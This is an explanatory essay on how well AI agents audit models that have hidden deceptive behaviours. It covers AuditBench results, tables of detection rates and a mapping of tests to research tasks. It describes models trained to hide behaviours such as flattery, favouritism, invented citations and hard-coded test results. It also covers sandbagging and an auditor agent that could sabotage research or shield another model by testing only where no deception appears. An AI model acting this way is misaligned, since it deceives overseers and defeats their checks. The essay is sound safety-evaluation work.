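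Every test within the 10 suspected kinds finds deception, as the auditor expects, so no number of these tests can reveal the mistake. Of the other 90 kinds, 30 also produce deception, so a test chosen at random from them has a one in three chance of exposing the mistake. Five such tests have an 87% chance of exposing it (1 − (2/3)⁵).

The table compares this case with two harder ones. In the first harder case, the model deceives on only half of its attempts at each of the 30 unsuspected kinds. In the second, it always deceives, but on only one unsuspected kind.

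| Random tests outside the suspected kinds | 30 more kinds, always deceptive | 30 more kinds, deceptive half the time | One more kind, always deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| 5 | 87% | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% | 11% |

Random tests take little effort and protect against a large mistake, but they are a poor way to find a rare trigger. To find one, the auditor needs an idea about where to look.

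Finding one unexpected deception also doesn't reveal the other 29, so the auditor has to work out what the affected prompts have in common. If the original 10 kinds all concerned the model's own errors, a new case in which it hid a flaw in its developer's product might suggest a broader rule that the auditor could test, such as hiding anything that would embarrass the company.

An auditor that suspects too many kinds of prompt can find its mistake by testing the kinds it suspects. If it suspected 40 kinds and only 10 of them produced deception, testing a suspected kind chosen at random would expose the mistake 75% of the time, and testing any other kind never would. A good test of an AI auditor should cover both mistakes, so researchers could train some models to deceive more widely than the opening evidence suggests and others more narrowly. They could then record which prompts the auditor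 chooses, whether it changes its account, and how well its final report matches what they trained the model to do.

### Finding behaviour that someone trained into a model

The closest published test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model, with or without extra tools, and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses correct.

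| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and replies whose opening words a second model has written | 51.6% |
| Conversation and user messages that the target model writes itself, from prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
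| Conversation and plain text that the target model continues, from openings by a second model | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse, even when they gave it relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues identify three reasons, and each is a failure at an operation that discovery tests measure.

Agents often chose poor tests. Having the target continue plain text was the most useful technique when a second model wrote a varied set of openings. When agents had to write the openings themselves, they didn't try the technique at all in two-thirds of the runs. When agents could write the first words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, so they learned little.

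Other agents followed misleading leads. Those that read the Petri records questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without the records. Half of them asked about ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, which agents without the records almost never considered. The honesty tool also produced misleading leads, because it made some models confess to faults they didn't have.

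Agents also failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri records described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

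In one of the successes, which closely resembles the auditor example, the target's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An agent that asks for feedback as an ordinary user will never see anything odd, and the agents rarely found this behaviour through conversation alone. When the target wrote user messages itself, it often invented people who worked at Anthropic. That clue led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs against one version of the model and 14 of 16 against another.

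The scores don't estimate the chance that an agent would catch a real problem. Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than about 2 points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed bad behaviour by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to find, because the training changes only a small part of the model.

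Better tools may make an auditor's choice of prompts less important. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by training a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method works in controlled settings, but how it compares with other auditing methods is still unknown.

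AuditBench doesn't test whether an agent can commit to one conclusion. A real auditor has to say which conclusion the evidence supports, but an AuditBench agent can give one right answer and nine wrong ones and still get full credit. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so an agent can never be right to report that it found nothing. Adding models without planted behaviours and asking for one answer with a stated confidence would fix both problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a current model might use the same tools much better.

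### Matching tests to research tasks

An agent can be useful without being good at every operation, as long as people know which ones to give it. The table pairs each operation with a task in safety research and a test that measures something similar.

| Operation | Safety research task | Test | A high score would justify | A low score would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Suggesting what a model's odd answers have in common | Invented worlds that need a new kind of law; AuditBench with the evidence supplied | Asking the agent for explanations that people then test | Giving no weight to its failure to find an explanation |
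| Choosing tests | Picking prompts for an audit | Rule games with both broad and narrow hidden rules; blicket machines | Letting it plan audits for familiar kinds of misbehaviour | Having a program choose some of the prompts at random |
| Reading results | Deciding whether an honest answer counts against suspected deception | Diagnosing simulated organisms from complete records | Letting it summarise experiments, with spot checks | Writing down what each hypothesis predicts before the agent sees the results |
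| Revising | Changing a suspicion after a surprising and possibly faulty result | Games with noisy answers or a rule that changes | Longer investigations between human reviews | Requiring a repeat experiment before it drops or defends an idea |
| Committing | Reporting that a model is safe enough for a particular use | Eleusis with penalties that vary from round to round | Using its stated confidence to decide which reports to check first | Ignoring its stated confidence |

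A high score on any of these tests is a reason to try the agent on the matching research task with someone checking its work, but it doesn't justify letting the agent work unsupervised. The games are much simpler than an audit, and Epoch AI's research tests show that a model can do extremely well on discovery tasks and still misinterpret its own experiment.

A low score is more useful than a high one, because most of the remedies take little effort. Choosing a few prompts at random is easy and protects against an agent that tests only for what it expects to find. If the agent turns out to be better at audits than at the test games, as scientists presumably are better at science than at the 2-4-6 task, little effort is wasted.

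The table applies most directly to agents that study whether benchmarks measure the right thing. These agents have no hidden test to catch a bad result, unlike the agents that worked on the ten failures.

### What the tests leave out

Every discovery task gives the agent the question to answer. In AuditBench, for example, the agent is told that the model has a hidden behaviour and that it has to find it. In research, someone first has to decide that a behaviour is worth looking for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't address a failure that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly.

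Researchers could test this choice by showing an agent the state of a field several years ago and asking which projects to pursue. But they would know the outcomes only of projects that people did. If the agent chose a project that everyone had overlooked, researchers couldn't tell whether it was a good choice.

The tests also assume that someone can find out the answer. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes some tasks as "unsafe to verify". The only conclusive way to learn whether a very capable model would misuse control of a power grid is to give it control of one. Researchers can use simulations and weaker models instead, and they can test whether an agent correctly predicts how larger models behave from studying smaller ones. But they must still judge whether what they observe in these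 settings would hold in the situation they care about. Wason's students could try again after announcing a wrong rule, but a mistake about such a model might lead to irreversible damage.

Finally, a score means little if the model isn't trying to do well or is trying to mislead. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith points out that even people who can reliably tell good research from bad can't tell whether a model has withheld better work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could only question the models couldn't identify the ones that were sandbagging.

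A model could also do well on the games and then sabotage the research. A model that can identify the tests that would expose a false belief can also avoid them. In the auditor example, an agent trying to protect the other model could run all its tests within the 10 suspected kinds and report the results accurately. Its record would look the same as that of an honest agent with a habit of positive testing. People who chose and ran five of the other tests themselves would probably discover the mistake in both cases, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent was honest.
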